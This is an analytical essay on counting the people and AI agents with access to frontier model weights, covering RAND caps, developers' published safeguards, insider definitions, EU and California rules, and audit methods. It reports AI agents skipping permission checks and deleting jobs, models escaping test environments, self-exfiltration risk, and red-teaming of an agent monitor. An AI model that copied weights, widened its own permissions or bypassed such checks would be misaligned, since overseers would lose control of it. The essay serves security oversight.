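OpenAI disputes that it neglects security, and its spokesperson told AsiaOne that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. If that is accurate, OpenAI has committed a lot of engineering time to security. At the invented developer, a quarter of the serving engineers alone would be 50 people, more than the 30 assumed to be building the interfaces.

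In 2023, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, was spending almost half of the working week on protecting model weights. Clinton told VentureBeat that year that researchers should feel the security team is helping them succeed while it keeps the weights safe. A company will struggle to persuade researchers that security is helping them if it removes their direct access before the interface works.

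### Counting AI agents

RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 apply to people, which made sense in 2024, when people did nearly all the research. AI agents now run experiments too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that models meant to automate AI research need extensive access to a company's code, training systems and computing power, which increases the damage they can do if they misbehave. The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to guard against insider threats that include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

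If each of the invented developer's 110 people runs 20 agents with the same permissions, 2,310 people and agents have direct access. The company could cut the number of people to ten, let thousands of agents do the work, and meet a limit on the number of people with access, although far more programs could copy the weights than before.

RAND's suggested limit of 50 output quotas is better suited to agents, because it applies to "accounts or identities". An agent with its own account would take one of the 50 quotas. This works only if agents don't use researchers' accounts, so each agent needs its own identity, linked to the person responsible for it.

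The agents should share that person's quota. If all 2,200 agents had their own allowance of 1 GB a month, together they could send out a full 1 TB model in about two weeks. Developers may also face pressure to give agents larger quotas, since agents can read far faster than people. It is safer to run the agents beside the weights and let only a short report out.

Adding agents to the number of people doesn't give a good measure of risk. Employees differ in their motives and judgement, while 2,000 copies of one model may all have the same flaw or fall for the same malicious instruction. If there is a 1% chance that such a flaw makes them try to copy the weights, the chance of an attempt is about 1% whether there are 20 copies or 2,000, but with 2,000 far more would try at once. Two copies of the same model also shouldn't count as two independent approvers under a two-person rule.

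The number of agents is also hard to interpret because the company may create a new agent for every task. If each of the 110 people starts 20 tasks a day, that creates 132,000 identities in 60 working days. A more useful record shows the largest number of agents with direct access at the same time, which models they run on, and what each type is allowed to do. It should also show whether agents can extend their own permissions, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks developers to report.

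People who can instruct an agent with direct access need to be on the list too. A researcher who can't open the weights might ask a debugging agent to copy them somewhere else. If 400 researchers can use that agent and nothing limits what it will do for them, the company has given 400 more people a way to reach the weights. The company can avoid this by giving the agent only the permissions of the person using it.

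Agents could also reduce the number of people who need direct access. An agent on an isolated network could inspect a checkpoint and write a one-page summary, so fewer researchers would need to enter the room. The company would then be relying on the agent instead of those researchers, which is a risk because OpenAI's models have already broken out of their test environments. Like an employee, each agent should therefore have only the access its task requires and lose it when the task ends.

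## Checking what developers say about who has access

Outsiders can't see a developer's access list, so they have to rely on what the company publishes. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have made public statements about who can access their weights or how they protect them. None of the statements below gives the number of people with access, but they show whom each company is trying to restrict and whom it leaves out.

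### Google's plans for unilateral access

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company first published in 2024, set out five levels of protection for weights.

| Level | Who can reach the weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone whom ordinary company access controls let in |
| 1 | A limited group, for the most valuable models |
| 2 | Only the core research team can reach raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need |
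| 3 | People who can reach raw weights alone must use hardened workstations that log more of what they do |
| 4 | Generally nobody, even with a colleague's approval |

Level 2 restricts only unilateral access, so other staff could still reach the weights with a colleague's approval. Google did not specify the size of the core research team or a limit on exceptions, so a team of 40 or 400 would comply. Only level 4 implies a figure, which is close to zero.

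The framework did not commit Google to any of these levels. It listed measures the company might apply and left for later which dangerous abilities would call for which level. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were still only proposing a limit on unilateral access, in the same paper that described how many people end up with access to a large model's weights.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels instead, but Google says in a footnote that it follows RAND's "security goals and principles" and not its benchmarks. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 people are benchmarks, so Google could claim level 3 without meeting them. To support this choice, Google quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

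Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or large-scale manipulation. That level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as a dedicated insider risk team and background checks on staff with sensitive access. Google recommends level 3 once its models have substantially sped up AI development, and says this level "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully replace any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

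Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because other companies apply the same security to similar models. But it says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended level. An outsider who knows the recommended level for a model therefore can't work out how many people can read its weights. The 2024 version was more informative because it at least named a team.

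Meta's framework of February 2025 would limit access to a core research team for a high-risk model and to a small number of experts for a critical-risk one, but it also gives no size for either group.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls in an appendix on weight security. They apply to models under ASL-3, the stronger of the two sets of protections Anthropic was using. At the time, those models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

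Several of the controls directly affect people with access. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain the weights. Privileged cloud accounts require reauthentication every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the credentials are valid.

These controls lower *p*, the risk per person in the formula for the chance of a leak, but we can't infer *n*, the number of people, from them. The published approval rule requires "a second employee" without specifying which employees qualify. If 200 people can approve each other's requests, an attacker could use any two of their accounts, whereas if only five security staff can approve, one of the two accounts must belong to one of those five. Anthropic redacted a footnote to this control for reasons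 of public safety, and the missing text may specify who can approve requests.

The appendix covers theft by outsiders and by "unsophisticated insiders". Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on access rather than skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department who can't get this access counts as unsophisticated.

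The excluded group is therefore almost identical to the group a developer has to count. Anthropic would need to know who is in it to determine whom its protections cover, so it may well have a figure, but the appendix doesn't give one.

In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the list and the definition in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It added that the model itself occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access", which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data. A count of employees would not include the model's access.

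The August 2026 report changed little. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report lists ten controls, redacts caveats on six without identifying which six, and still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic argues that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It also expects stopping them to get harder as it adds data centres with uneven security, as models improve faster than defences, and as tighter rules for customers make stealing the weights more attractive.

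The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to Anthropic excluding states from the attackers it protects against when it has an unreleased model whose theft would be extremely bad. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, across the industry, theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's own protections do not cover such insiders. The company presents the recommendation as a goal for everyone, so it hasn't broken a promise, but the gap shows how far Anthropic thinks it still has to go.

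The August report also describes an incident relevant to any count of who has access. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents that skipped permission checks. One of them deleted many jobs, which led Anthropic to discover the agents. Neither commentary mentions weights in discussing the incident, but a list of approved access requests would probably not have included these agents. thezvi quotes Anthropic admitting that its automated monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

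### The dispute over who is an insider

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders had already caused an argument under its 2025 policy. In that policy, Anthropic promised to protect ASL-3 weights from most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees", but not from insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka argued that the cloud companies that run Claude made this promise impossible to keep:

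1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of its weights probably sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could order a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs.
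4. A competent team with that much access could copy the weights out of a machine's memory.

The fourth step depends on the hardware, and confidential computing would make it much harder. Anthropic had co-written a paper on how to use confidential computing. Habryka took the paper as a sign that the data centres did not yet meet its recommendations, which is a reasonable guess but not direct evidence.

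Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied its ASL-3 requirements in every environment, including the cloud, but couldn't discuss particular partners. Clinton later added that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

A second reply from Anthropic's side also argued that "insider" naturally covers people at a partner company who have authorised access, and that a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supports this reading. The writer doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He or she was mainly worried that individuals and small terrorist groups would get hold of the models of the time, and thought that theft by a cloud company added little to that risk.

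Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka objected mainly to the wording and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

The wording greatly affects how many people count as insiders. Habryka estimated that Anthropic's broad definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Anthropic's side replied that people inside the company would outnumber those outside it, and that thousands of people at partners surely didn't have authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data centre's staff can have without being authorised to read the weights.

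Neither figure is a count. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for 100 people and 86% for 2,000. The 86% is too high for a group that includes data centre staff, since many of them would find it much harder than a researcher to get the weights out. Even so, the difference shows why a developer has to define the group before anyone can judge the risk.

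Anthropic's policy has a problem under either definition of "insider". If only people with authorised access are insiders, a cloud company technician who steals weights without authority is an outsider, so the policy promised to stop a corporate team from using that technician. If everyone who can reach the machines is an insider, the policy excluded far more people than most readers realised. Habryka is right that the text needed an explicit exception for cloud companies or a clearer definition of "insider".

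The person who replied from Anthropic promised to press for a clarification, but the definition in the February 2026 report still doesn't specify whether a partner's staff can be insiders. In the same report, Anthropic says it dropped the detailed lists of required controls from its policy because they were too rigid. The change gives its security team more freedom to adapt but leaves outsiders with fewer specific promises to check.

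### OpenAI's code and its weights

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said some staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily.

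Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which was kept in one shared repository. Anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. According to the version of the story on AsiaOne, the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used work platforms.

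OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously.

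If OpenAI's statement is accurate, access to the shared code did not let anyone read the weights. But the statement doesn't reveal how many people can access the weights where they are stored. Readable code can also help a thief indirectly, for example by showing which programs load the weights and how those programs check permissions. The employees' complaints are stronger evidence that many people could learn how OpenAI builds its models, which a short access list for weights would not prevent.

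The same story covers a criminal case that could easily be mistaken for a theft of weights. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI company.

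The charge concerns eavesdropping, not weights, and a court has yet to decide whether it is true, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an employee is to leak a model. If the allegations are true, they show that outsiders with money approach engineers at frontier developers, and that a company's own AI tools can help an insider find sensitive information.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal limit on who can access model weights. Companies that sign it commit to giving access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and to auditing those permissions at least every six months. They also commit to limiting how many people can reach the weights through an interface that the company hasn't hardened against theft. Google's 2026 framework uses nearly the same language, listing "hardening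 interface-access to unreleased model parameters" among its security measures.

The code doesn't give a number, so a company could cut the group from 900 people to 800 and argue that it had limited access. Signing is also voluntary, although companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

The code is more useful for the records it requires. A company can't audit its permissions twice a year without a list of who has them, so a regulator could ask for the list. The code also calls for background checks on people who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it, so the checks cover administrators as well as approved researchers.

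California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't cap the number of people with access to weights or require developers to disclose that number.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. A false number could lead to a fine, which makes a published number more credible but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave it out.

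It would be hard to set one legal cap on the number of staff with access for every developer, because the right number depends on the grade of access and on which interfaces the company has built. It would be easier to require companies to report their number using a standard definition. Regulators could then compare developers and track whether each one's number was rising or falling.

### Questions to ask about a number

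When a developer does give a number, these questions should reveal most of the ways in which it could mislead:

1. Which models does it cover, and does it include unreleased models, older ones and versions trained not to refuse?
2. Which grade of access does it count, and are there separate figures for the others?
3. Does it count everyone with the technical ability, or only those with permission?
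4. Does it cover only standing access, or also people who could get access on request?
5. Does it leave out contractors, visiting researchers, cloud companies' staff or AI agents?
6. Who checked the logs, and did the logs cover every copy?

An auditor should compare the company's list of who has access with the logs, which show which accounts opened the weights, and with the permission settings, which show which accounts could have. With 110 people, the auditor can check every one. With thousands of automated accounts, a random sample is enough to find large gaps. If the company's list omits 5% of the accounts that opened the weights, a random sample of 60 accounts that opened them will include at least one omitted account about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60).

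Logs don't show who could open the weights but never has, and permission settings are often too complicated to read reliably. The auditor can test who has access by storing a dummy file with the same protections as the weights and asking randomly chosen staff to try to open it. Suppose the invented developer claims that 110 of its 2,000 technical staff have direct access, and the auditor tests 40 of the other 1,890. If three succeed, about 140 more people probably have access. Because the sample is small, the number of additional people could be anywhere from about 30 to 380, but the claim that only 110 have access would clearly be wrong.

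Other kinds of testing don't replace this. Google describes regular penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in. These can find a weakness that lets someone reach the weights, but they don't list everyone who already has access.

Publishing the total number of staff with access would reveal little to attackers, though companies may object that it would help them. A spy who wants to bribe a researcher needs names and can already find many of them on published papers. Details such as which team approves access requests are more sensitive, and a company could share them with only a regulator or an outside auditor.

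### Testing Anthropic's approval rule

No developer discussed here has published the number of staff with access to weights, but the same questions can be used to check other claims about access. The table applies them to the rule in Anthropic's February 2026 report that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights.

| Question | What the report establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
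| Which models? | Models under ASL-3 | How many people can reach the weights of models outside ASL-3 |
| Which grade of access? | "Access requests for model weights" | Whether approval lets someone read the weights freely or only use them through an interface |
| Permission or ability? | People who ask for access need a colleague's approval | Whether an administrator could get around the rule |
| Standing or on request? | The rule covers requests, and the report's definition of insiders refers to both kinds of access | How many people have persistent access and no longer need to ask |
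| Who is left out? | The second person must be an employee | Whether the rule binds cloud companies' staff and AI agents |
| Who checked? | Anthropic has tried to align its security programme broadly with standards such as ISO 27001 | Whether anyone outside the company has compared the approvals with the logs |

The rule offers real protection, because one stolen account should not be enough to get new access. But it is compatible with either 20 or 2,000 people having access. Even under the rule, an Anthropic employee may be able to reach the weights alone once a colleague has approved the request.

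Outside reviewers have looked at related parts of Anthropic's security. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Outsiders should test the access list in the same way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi.

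Anthropic could answer most of the open questions with three figures for each of its most capable models: how many people and agents had persistent access in the past three months, how many others could have requested it, and how many people at partner companies could reach the machines. None of these figures would identify an employee or describe a weakness. An outside auditor could check them against the logs and permission settings.
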